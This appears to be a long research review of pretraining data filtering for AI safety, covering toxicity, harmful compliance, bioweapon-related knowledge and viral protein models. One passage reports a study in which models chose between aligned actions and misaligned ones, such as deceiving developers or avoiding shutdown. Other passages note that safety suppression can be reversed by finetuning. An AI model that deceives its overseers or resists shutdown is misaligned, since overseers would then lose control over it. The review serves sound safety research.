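| + moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| + tags | 8.4 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

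The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But this model was only five points worse than the standard one, and the team seem to have trained each version once, so the gap could be partly chance. The comparison is also unusual. The makers of the web corpus had already selected its pages for educational value, so the standard model had seen little of the abuse on the open web, and the strict scale removed a lot of text that most developers would keep.

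The later steps are harder to attribute to chance. Rewritten text lowered compliance by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1. Moral education had the smallest effect of the three, although Maini and colleagues describe it as the largest gain. None of these additions contained the harmful pages in their original form, so if the models gained an understanding of harm, they got it from text about harmful things.

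Because Llama did the rewriting, it is uncertain whether understanding the harmful material made the model safer. Meta had already given Llama safety training, so a model trained on its text may pick up its caution. The refusal dialogues also directly train the model to refuse, much like the examples in post-training. A useful control would be to train a model on *harmless* pages that Llama had rewritten in the same formats. If that model were just as safe, the subject matter of the harmful pages would be irrelevant.

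Tags reduced compliance with harmful requests to 8.4%, but the method also changes how the model generates answers, so the data alone probably don't account for the whole drop. Including the tags in pretraining did matter. When the team introduced them only in post-training, the model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics finetuning.

General performance barely changed. The averages differ by less than a point, and the safe-only model lost just 0.1. But three of the nine benchmarks were too hard for these models to show much about general performance. The models scored 27–29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, 19–21% on a five-option common-sense test, and 5–8% on GSM8K. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, is more informative. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text risks losing a lot of factual knowledge, but their safe-only model scored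 only 0.6 points lower on TriviaQA. The versions with rewritten text lost about two points.

A model could also become safer by refusing too much. The team tested for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and found the safety-pretrained model at least as helpful as the standard one. However, they mention a modest rise in unnecessary refusals in their introduction.

### When should the interventions begin?

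Maini and colleagues made all their changes from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, tested whether it would be better to wait. They again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then. They ran the comparison both with and without tags.

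With ordinary generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. The pattern was similar after post-training, but after finetuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With tag-based generation, starting immediately was best in all three tests. But when the team tried to bypass the models' safety training, starting at 20% or 60% made tag-based generation much more robust, and timing made no clear difference to ordinary generation.

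The safe-only model did badly again in a separate set of training runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation for Maini and colleagues' result. The confirmation is not fully independent, because the data, the model design and several of the researchers were the same.

The effect of timing is less certain, because a model that starts seeing rewritten text and refusals later also sees less of both. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation because more of this text didn't consistently make models safer. Quantity could still explain the results if a medium amount is best. One could separate timing from quantity by giving every model the same number of rewritten tokens and changing only when they appear.

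The study also measured general performance. The last column is the average of the published scores on the six benchmarks other than TriviaQA.

| Start of interventions | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 37.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| After 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| After 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 40.5 |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1 | 6.0 | 41.1 |

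Sam and colleagues conclude that the interventions don't noticeably harm performance and that starting them early may even help. Nearly all of the benefit is on TriviaQA, where the safe-only model scored less than half as well as the model trained with rewritten text from the beginning. Perhaps the rewritten pages restored facts that the filter had removed. But Maini and colleagues found that adding rewritten text slightly lowered their TriviaQA score. Their scores were also far higher for very similar models (34.6 against 6.0 for the safe-only models), so the two teams presumably ran the test differently. Sam and colleagues didn't include a model trained on the whole corpus, so we can't tell from their table how much the filtering itself lowered performance.

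### Does a model have to understand harm to avoid it?

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and Maini and colleagues both favour the idea that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with their own experiment, in which models trained without text about dangerous biology lacked that knowledge and were slow to acquire it even when retrained on such text. They proposed that the idea holds only for propensities, which are tendencies such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, and which require no particular facts. Hazardous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so they expect filtering to remove it durably.

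Post-training may explain the difference. It teaches a model to do what people ask, mostly with harmless requests, and the model will also comply with harmful requests unless it can tell them apart. Filtering the pretraining data can't remove that willingness, but it may remove what the model needs to recognize harmful requests. If a fact is missing, though, the model can't give it even when it is willing to answer. Maini and colleagues' safety scores mostly measure willingness, because the automatic judge checked whether an answer was a clear and substantial attempt at the harmful task but wasn't told to require correct facts.

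O'Brien and colleagues tested their proposal on two of Maini and colleagues' models, which had similar general ability but differed in whether their training text had been filtered. The filtered model was only slightly better at withstanding retraining on harmful examples, and it was substantially easier to lead into harmful answers through some kinds of prompting. This fits the proposal, but the researchers caution that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

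Filtering can change a model's propensities. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter greatly reduced toxic output from base models. The proposal therefore has to be about whether the improvement survives post-training, later finetuning and deliberate misuse.

A model that can recognise harm also doesn't necessarily avoid it. Sam and colleagues trained probes to separate safe text from harmful text. The probes worked best on models that had the interventions from the start, especially with tags. But with ordinary generation, those models were less safe than models that got the interventions later. The clearer separation improved safety mainly when the tag-based method used it.

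In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), including O'Brien, studied a different propensity in larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They wrote scenarios in which an AI system chooses between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They then used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines, from the pretraining data. They replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the data, by repeating other documents.

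The base model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered data. On a second set of questions, based on textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. Each question had two options, so random choice would give 50%. The unfiltered model therefore had hardly any preference, while the filtered model clearly preferred the aligned action, so removing text can make a model less inclined to choose misaligned actions.

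Adding good examples worked much better. The team left the data unfiltered and added synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the total, and the rates fell to 9% and 6%. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, this model chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model without the additions. The additions lowered average performance on seven standard benchmarks by at most four percentage points, which is no smaller than many of the losses researchers have attributed to filtering.

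Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on the first set of questions, but after the same post-training it did better. They suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may have made the behaviour easier to train away, as with toxicity in the 4chan experiment. But the documents also explained why the AI had rejected the acceptable option, so the model may have learned how the two options differ, as well as seeing more bad examples.

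The other half of the proposal, about precise knowledge, also needs a qualification. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters on statements about invented drugs and their effects. Some statements went from a drug to its effect, as a warning about side effects does. Others went from an effect to a drug that causes it, and the team counted these as harmful if the effect was dangerous. When the team removed only the harmful statements, the models could still infer much of the forbidden information from the warnings, and often revealed it after further finetuning weakened their refusals.

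In an artificial world containing little besides drugs and their effects, removing every mention of a dangerous effect almost eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Keeping the warnings and inserting short safety judgements into the text preserved accuracy and prevented most of the harmful answers. A filter can fail to remove a precise fact if the model can work it out from the remaining text. Because the artificial world is so narrow, the size of the accuracy loss is weak evidence of what would happen when filtering a real corpus.

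### An experiment to decide between the explanations

The existing studies don't establish whether the kind of content is what matters, because they differ in other ways too. The biology experiment used models four times as large as Maini and colleagues', had no post-training in its main comparison, and tested factual recall with multiple-choice questions. Maini and colleagues post-trained their models and measured compliance. The targeted content was a small part of the corpus in the biology experiment, but was spread across many subjects in Maini and colleagues' study. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal combines two properties, precision and rarity, and either could explain why filtering worked for biology.

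A researcher could separate them by planting harmless, made-up facts and habits in a corpus. The facts could be details of an imaginary country's history, and the habits could include mocking anyone who asks about trains. Half of the facts and half of the habits would each appear in 100 documents, and the rest would each appear in 100,000. A filter that removed 95% of these documents would leave 5 for each rare item and 5,000 for each common one. The researcher would train models with and without the filter, post-train them all to withhold the facts and avoid the habits, finetune them on mathematics, and then test which facts and habits had returned.

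| If this explanation is right | Rare fact | Common fact | Rare habit | Common habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model must see harmful behaviour to avoid it, but this doesn't apply to precise, rare knowledge | Filtering helps | Filtering helps little | Filtering doesn't help, or makes it worse | Filtering doesn't help, or makes it worse |
| Only the number of remaining documents matters | Filtering helps | Filtering helps little | Filtering helps | Filtering helps little |

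The rare habit, mocking people, is the deciding case. If the filtered models mocked people more often than the unfiltered ones after the mathematics finetuning, filtering would have removed something that post-training needed. If the habit disappeared as reliably as the rare fact, then abuse and compliance are hard to filter out only because their sources are so widespread. A third set of models, trained on filtered text plus articles explaining why the mockery is unkind, would show whether describing the habit is as useful as showing examples of it. The researcher would need several training runs for each version, because the five-point difference between Maini and colleagues' first two models is small enough to be partly due to chance.

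## Does removing biological-threat text lower a language model's general performance?

Knowledge of dangerous biology comes from a small share of a corpus, mostly scientific papers, so removing that text should harm a model's other abilities less than removing toxic text does. Two teams have pretrained language models with and without such text to test its effect. In both experiments, the filtered models did clearly worse on questions about topics close to weapons work and about as well as the unfiltered ones on most general tests. There is less evidence about ordinary biology, where a loss is most likely.

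O'Brien and colleagues, who have published the fuller account, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of English web pages, then on a final annealing mix of 50 billion tokens. Half of that mix was more web text, and the rest was mainly academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of following instructions. The team included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would learn some risky biology that filtering could prevent.

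They compared the blocklist alone with the two-stage filter, which adds the classifier to spare some flagged documents. In pretraining, the blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents (about 34.5 million). They produced four filtered models by using either filter in either stage of training.

The researchers measured how much knowledge the filters removed using the biology questions from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The 1,273 questions cover topics such as virology, the history of bioterrorism, and modified viruses used to carry genes into cells.

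O'Brien and colleagues scored each model on these questions with two tests. One was an ordinary multiple-choice test, limited to the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. The other used 1,076 questions that could be answered without listing the options together. For each question, the team computed the probability the model gave each answer separately and took the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both tests, and "threat knowledge" in the table is the average of the two scores. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. All figures are percentages.

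| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Threat knowledge | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.66 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.90 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 30.38 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.50 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 | 57.37 |
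| Two-stage | Blocklist | 30.97 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 | 56.22 |

The team call the second-row combination the strong filter and the third-row one the weak filter. All four combinations reduced threat knowledge to about 30%, and they differed too little to be ranked. On the test without visible options, the filtered models did little better than guessing (24% to 27%). They scored 34% to 37% on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because a model can rule out some options without knowing the subject.

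Filtering seems to have done almost no harm to general performance. The strong filter lowered the general average by half a point, and the other three combinations raised it.

The results are less reassuring on MMLU, the broadest test of factual knowledge in the table. All four filtered models scored below the unfiltered one, by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model's 44.92% is about 20 points above chance. The strong filter removed 1.7 of those points, or 9%. The paper's abstract reports no observed degradation in unrelated capabilities, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the study that the strong filter caused slight regressions on MMLU.

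The team compared all four filtered models with the same unfiltered model, so their lower scores are not four independent confirmations of a loss. If the unfiltered model scored a point too high by chance, all four would look a point worse. Some of the results suggest noise on this scale. The gentler two-stage filter keeps more text than the blocklist, so using it in pretraining should preserve more knowledge, but the models pretrained with it scored slightly lower on MMLU than their counterparts pretrained with the blocklist (43.16% against 43.21%, and 43.91% against 44.82%). The gentler filter did raise scores when used in the annealing stage, by 1.6 points in one comparison and 0.75 in the other.

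### Why did LAMBADA scores rise?

LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit of filtering. The weak filter raised the average of the four tests by 1.83 points, and 1.74 of those came from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA. On the other three tests, the unfiltered model averages 59.0%, the weakly filtered model 59.2% and the strongly filtered model 58.3%.

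One possible cause of the gains on LAMBADA is that the team filled gaps in the annealing mix with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. Both models with two-stage filtering during annealing gained about five points or more, whereas those with the blocklist at that stage gained less than two. It is hard to see why text full of biological terms would improve predictions about fiction, but the added documents may have been longer or better written than those they replaced.

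Measurement noise probably matters more. O'Brien and colleagues report two LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.08% in the main comparison and 51.87% in a later experiment, without explaining the difference. The model with the weak filter scored almost the same both times (54.05% and 54.10%), so its gain over the unfiltered model shrinks from about seven points to about two.

How much the strong filter appears to lower performance also depends on the choice of baseline. The unfiltered model averaged 57.34% on the four tests in the later experiment, compared with 56.05% in the main one. If the higher figure is the better estimate, the strong filter lowered the average by 1.8 points rather than 0.5.

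The later experiment also shows how easily LAMBADA scores change. The team wanted to know whether the filtered model scored poorly on WMDP only because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They therefore trained both models a little longer on about 36 million tokens of such questions, after removing any that the blocklist flagged.

| Model | Threat knowledge (multiple choice) | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
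|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, before extra training | 43.55 | 45.70 | 76.55 | 51.87 | 55.22 |
| Weak filter, before extra training | 33.87 | 44.74 | 76.66 | 54.10 | 55.84 |
| Unfiltered, after extra training | 45.62 | 43.57 | 75.69 | 61.58 | 55.68 |
| Weak filter, after extra training | 35.83 | 41.58 | 76.22 | 61.73 | 55.70 |

The extra training on exam questions raised LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points. So little training can't have taught the models much about reading novels. It probably made them more likely to give a single short answer, which LAMBADA requires. After the same extra training, both models scored almost the same on LAMBADA, so the filtered model's earlier lead probably didn't reflect better comprehension.

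The gap in threat knowledge remained after the extra training, which supports the team's view that the filtered model really lacked the facts. The gap on MMLU grew from 1.0 to 2.0 points. These figures come from only one model of each kind, but they are the study's best evidence that even the weak filter removes a little general knowledge.

### What happened to ordinary biology?

The filter is especially likely to remove harmless text about biology and medicine by mistake. A random sample of the blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "hematopoiesis" (blood cell formation) and "Taq DNA polymerase", a common laboratory enzyme. The team kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in target papers, so many terms are also common in harmless research. Among other documents, the weak filter removed a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease,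 a study of patients with hepatitis B, and a report on lung transplant rejection.

O'Brien and colleagues checked for such damage by testing the models on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They report the results only in a bar chart, without exact scores, and describe the effects of filtering on general capabilities as minor. Their statement that there was no apparent net loss is explicitly about non-biological capabilities, so it doesn't cover these questions.

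MMLU also has only 454 questions in these two subjects, so a difference of four or five points between two models could be chance. Many of the questions are about cells, inheritance and evolution, which ordinary web pages and Wikipedia cover thoroughly. A model could answer them well without much of what it would have learned from papers on hepatitis or transplant rejection.

MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions would be more revealing, but the team excluded them from both the biology and non-biology scores because they overlap with WMDP. Excluding them is sensible for a test meant to separate the forget domain from the retain domain, but it leaves the study with no separate measure of benign virology, the subject closest to the one the filter targeted.

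Biology alone probably can't explain the strong filter's lower score on MMLU. If every subject counts equally, the four biology-related subjects (high school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics) would have to fall by an average of 24 points to lower the 57-subject average by 1.7. A drop that large would take a model from about 50% to the level of guessing, and the high school and college biology scores fell much less than that. The rest of the loss must come from other subjects or noise. Medicine is a plausible source, since the non-biology score still includes anatomy, clinical knowledge, nutrition and professional medicine.

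Some of the ten-point drop in the threat-knowledge score, which counts as a success, is also a loss to legitimate researchers. For example, one WMDP question asks which type of virus transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone developing a gene therapy needs to know this, and a model that can no longer answer is less useful to them. The WMDP questions cover harmless facts so that the test could be published, and such facts tend to have harmless uses. The benchmark can't measure how much of the drop is a loss of this kind.

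People can supply the removed knowledge to a model later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies with private models could use this by giving only trusted users' sessions access to a database of sensitive biology.

### How much computation does the filter need?

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that two-stage filtering of the whole corpus took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ for training one model:

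$$\frac{2.62 \times 10^{20}}{3.14 \times 10^{22}} \approx 0.83\%.$$

Scanning the documents accounted for less than a third of this. About half went to a language model that rewrote papers as lectures, articles and exams, so that the classifier would detect risky biology in forms other than scientific papers. A developer needs to do this rewriting only once. The compute needed for filtering also doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on the text, so for a model with ten times as many parameters and the same corpus, the share would be under 0.1%.

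The filter took about 18% as much hardware time as training a model, far more than the 0.83% estimated from operation counts. It ran on 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, while training took about 15,600. The 0.83% estimate leaves out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, and a small classifier may use graphics processors less efficiently than a large training run does. Filtering still takes a modest amount of computing time, and a developer can reuse the filtered corpus for every model trained on it.

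A cheaper alternative is to pretrain on everything and suppress the knowledge afterwards. The team tested circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It had a similarly small effect on general performance and suppressed threat knowledge, as measured by multiple-choice questions, slightly better than filtering. But further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly reversed the suppression, while the filtered models' threat knowledge stayed as low as before. Developers who release a model's weights can't control what users train it on, so for them this durability may justify the cost of a filter.

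### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested six ways of scoring documents to filter out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | What determines a document's score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned classifier | A small language model's judgement, learned from labelled examples | Moderate |
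| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement, following written rules | High |
| Holdout loss, finetuned | How much better a model trained on harmful documents predicts the text than an ordinary model does | High |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, but the second model has only read harmful documents in its prompt | High |
| FastText | Which words and pairs of words occur | Very low |
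| Name matching | How densely the text mentions listed names | Lowest |

The two holdout-loss methods rely on a model steeped in harmful text finding similar text unsurprising. If $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $L_{\text{harmful}}$ are the two models' losses on document $d$, one can write the score as

$$s(d) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(d) - L_{\text{harmful}}(d).$$

A high score means that familiarity with harmful documents made this one much easier to predict.

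The team compared the methods (except name matching, which looks for only some kinds of harm) by their F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A filter's F1 score is high only when the filter catches most harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has 98% recall and 44% precision on their test set, which gives an F1 of 0.61. On Anthropic's own test documents, the prompted classifier reached 0.96 and the finetuned one 0.94.

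Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire corpus would have been too expensive, so the team built their pretraining filters around the finetuned classifier. They tested it alone, with name matching, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. For each filter, they pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples, because the team drew the filtered set from a larger pool. The results therefore don't include the performance that a developer without spare text would also lose by training on less data.

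The finetuned classifier worked best on its own. Adding name matching didn't consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents with listed names.

The models answered WMDP questions, and the team expressed each filtered model's result as the share of above-chance accuracy that it kept. If $a_f$ is the filtered model's accuracy, $a_u$ the unfiltered model's, and $r$ the accuracy from guessing, then at the threshold they selected

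$$\frac{a_f - r}{a_u - r} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

The team reports that filtering reduced the model's margin over random guessing by 33%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. The relative figure is large partly because the unfiltered model scored not far above chance. For a model that scored 75%, the same 2.9-point drop would be a reduction of only 6%.

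Chen and colleagues at Anthropic give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for both accuracies. If that is one standard error, the drop is real, but its relative size could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced threat knowledge by 67%. The two studies used different questions and models, and they also had different priorities. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which they saw no significant loss in other capabilities.

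The researchers looked for losses in five areas. Natural science, which they tested with MMLU's biology and chemistry questions, was most at risk. Filters that removed too much mainly hurt performance there, so the team used it to choose between filters. At the selected threshold, they found no significant drop in natural science, in MMLU as a whole, or in predicting prose and computer code. The mathematics results were noisier. Filtering appeared to lower the score at some thresholds and raise it at others, which looks more like chance than a steady loss.

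### Why did the best classifier fail on real documents?

The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score but made the pretraining filter worse. When the team used it as a second step after the finetuned classifier, the resulting models showed slightly more knowledge of weapons-related topics than unfiltered models did. The increase may be noise, but it is unclear why adding the second step eliminated the reduction in that knowledge.

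Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents were too unlike real ones. They had no labelled web pages, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless documents by answering MMLU's science questions, and a version of it without the usual refusals write harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The documents were therefore all exam answers in much the same style, labelled only by which exam the question came from. The prompted classifier was also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have made documents by the same model easier to judge.

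Real pages can be hard to classify. A paper may spend most of its length on a vaccine trial and mention a relevant fact about a virus in its methods section, and a news story may name several pathogens without explaining anything. The team also suggest that harm in this field is too subtle to define easily in written rules, and that a model learns to tell harmful text from harmless text better from labelled examples.

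The prompted classifier may also have judged harm correctly while the benchmark measured something other than harm. WMDP tests knowledge of facts that are harmless in themselves, and many of the answers appear in ordinary research papers. A classifier prompted with rules about weapons content could reasonably clear those papers. The filter would then keep the text from which a model learns to answer WMDP questions, even if it removed more explicit material. Reading a sample of the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed would help to settle this. The team checked samples of the text their classifiers flagged and found them correctly identified, but such a check can't reveal what a filter has missed.

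O'Brien and colleagues reduced the same problem by adding about 75,000 web pages to the examples for training and testing their classifier. Their blocklist had flagged these pages, and Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, had labelled them. Adding them made the test harder, lowering the blocklist's precision from 58% on the original test set, which was mostly scientific papers, to 44%.

### How large a loss could these tests miss?

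A finding of "no significant drop" means the measured difference was small compared with the noise, so the filter may still have done some damage. For example, if an unfiltered model scores 35% on a four-option science test, and the filtered and unfiltered models' accuracies each have a standard error of 0.4 points, as in Anthropic's WMDP results, a drop would have to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant. The unfiltered model scores only ten points above the 25% expected from guessing, so filtering could remove a tenth of that margin without causing a significant drop.

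Anthropic's scores for prose and code can hide a loss in another way. Their formula is

$$\text{score} = 2 - \frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{filtered}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{unfiltered}}},$$

so 1 means no change, and a 1% rise in perplexity gives 0.99. That looks trivial on a chart where the weapons score falls to 0.67. But perplexity is insensitive to fairly large changes in training. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, removing a random tenth of the text from a 6.9-billion-parameter model's 500 billion tokens would lower this score only to about 0.993.

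The size of the models limits both studies. Anthropic's team describes its model only as medium-sized, and the model's score of 33.7% on WMDP suggests that it was barely capable enough for multiple-choice tests to be informative. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), which describes a competition to design better tests for early training, notes that benchmarks such as MMLU give noisy results for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters during their first 200 billion tokens. Scores are close to chance, so they barely distinguish one model from another.

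O'Brien and colleagues' models were larger and trained for longer, but they still did much worse on biology questions than others of similar size. Their unfiltered model correctly answered 53% of all the WMDP biology questions, compared with 67% for OLMo 2 7B and 72% for Llama 3.1 8B after post-training. Stronger models learn more of the rare details in specialist papers, so they can lose more when a filter removes those papers. A result from a weak model may therefore understate how much filtering would reduce a stronger model's performance.

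The experiments rule out a large general loss at these sizes. The strong filter removed one document in twelve from pretraining, yet the model's scores on PIQA and HellaSwag stayed within a point of the unfiltered model's, and its MMLU score fell by less than two points in the main comparison. The filter was still strong enough to remove two-thirds of the above-chance threat knowledge.

To rule out a small loss in benign biology, researchers would need a different kind of study, in which they decide in advance what loss is acceptable and then show that the true difference is very unlikely to exceed it. With a limit of one percentage point, they would need roughly 10,000 questions, over twenty times as many as MMLU has for school and college biology. They would also need several training runs both with and without the filtering, because adding questions doesn't measure how much identically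 trained models differ.

Some of this work is already possible without any pretraining. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has released O'Brien and colleagues' baseline model and its filtered counterparts. Its public description of the baseline, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, explains how to load them with standard software. Another team could run all the models on tests of immunology, infectious disease and clinical medicine and publish the scores for each subject. That would show whether the small loss on MMLU is concentrated near the removed text, but not whether larger models lose more.

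### What developers disclose about their own filters

O'Brien and colleagues complained that developers disclose too little about how they filter harmful content, referring to documents for Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and several OpenAI systems, including gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. They repeat the criticism in the version of their paper published in 2026.

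The missing details matter most for open-weight models such as gpt-oss. Anyone can retrain them, so their developers can't rely on refusals or on monitoring how people use them. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss by finetuning it to elicit dangerous capabilities, but O'Brien and colleagues note that its report omits the number of examples and training steps.

Chen and colleagues' post includes a formula, a threshold and a comparison of classifiers, which makes it much more specific than any of these documents. But it describes an experiment, doesn't link the filter to any released Claude model, and gives no figure for the share of documents removed.

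Companies have a reason to be careful about what they publish, since a detailed description of the removed text could help someone find it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they filtered out and redacted parts of their language-model prompts, but they still published their code, the share of documents removed and the benchmark scores for every filter combination. A company could likewise report how much text it removed and how a filtered and an unfiltered model compared on ordinary biology, without revealing anything about weapons.

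## What is lost when viral data are removed from protein and genome models?

Developers of biological models also filter their training data, and some have published more about the capabilities lost than makers of general-purpose language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, known as residues, of 20 standard kinds, each represented by a letter. A protein language model trains on millions of these chains by predicting hidden residues. Researchers use such models to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or design new proteins. Genome models learn from the four letters of DNA in a similar way. The same abilities could help someone make a virus more dangerous, and developers usually release the weights, so they can't rely on monitoring users. EvolutionaryScale therefore removed viral sequences from the training data for ESM3-open, its public protein model, and the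 Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) from the data for Evo 2, a genome model.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of such exclusions in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They took data from UniRef50, a public database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group, and trained models on the full data and on four filtered versions. The models used the design of ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

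| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Each filter also removes everything the narrower filters remove. "Close relatives" are sequences at least 30% identical to a viral protein over most of their length. The team used only the two broadest filters at 3 billion parameters, because training at that size is expensive. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, and three of the four filters removed less than 1% of the sequences. A shortage of data is therefore a much weaker explanation for any loss here than in the toxicity experiments.

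### Three tests of what a protein model knows

The first test measures loss. The researchers hide one residue at a time, so this model, unlike those in earlier sections, can use the sequence on both sides of the gap. Loss is given in nats, which use the natural logarithm. A model that assigned equal probability to all 20 residues would have a loss of 3.0 nats.

The second test is about mutations. In a deep mutational scan, laboratory scientists make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works. To predict the effect of replacing residue $a$ with residue $b$ at position $i$, the researchers hide the residue there, $x_i$, and use the rest of the protein, $x^{(i)}$, to compute

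$$s = \log p(x_i = b \mid x^{(i)}) - \log p(x_i = a \mid x^{(i)}).$$

If the model gives the original residue a probability of 0.6 and the replacement 0.006, the score is −4.6, which predicts a harmful mutation. The team then compared the model's ranking of the variants with the ranking from laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for 31 scans of viral proteins and 186 scans of other proteins, all from ProteinGym, a standard collection.

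The third test concerns protein shape. A protein folds, so residues far apart along the chain can end up touching. The team trained a simple probe on 20 non-viral proteins to predict these contacts from the model's attention, the numbers that determine how much each residue's representation depends on every other residue. For a protein with 300 residues, they took the probe's 300 most confident predictions about pairs at least 24 positions apart and counted how many of those pairs touch. They tested 1,403 viral proteins and an equal number of non-viral proteins of similar size.

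Removing all viral proteins had these effects on the viral tests:

| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

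The damage grows with model size, as it does in text models, because larger unfiltered models learn much more about viruses than smaller ones do, while filtered models improve less.

### Did performance on other proteins suffer?

Removing all viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The team's unfiltered 650-million-parameter model had a loss 0.076 nats higher than the original ESM-2 of the same size, which trained for over three times as many steps. Training for fewer steps therefore seems to have affected the loss about ten times as much as filtering did, though the original model may have trained on some of the test proteins.

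Maiwald and colleagues also showed that any average change was smaller than 0.02 nats. This is stronger evidence than the studies of biological-threat text provide, because those studies only failed to find a significant loss. But Maiwald and colleagues' test accounts only for variation among the 3,000 test proteins. They trained each model once, so they couldn't measure how much two identically trained models would differ.

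The contrast between viral and other proteins is clearest in mutation prediction. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation rose by 0.232 on non-viral proteins and 0.196 on viral ones. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, the gains were 0.231 and 0.071, respectively. Filtering therefore preserved 99% of the gain from scaling on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. The 36% estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) because it is based on 31 scans.

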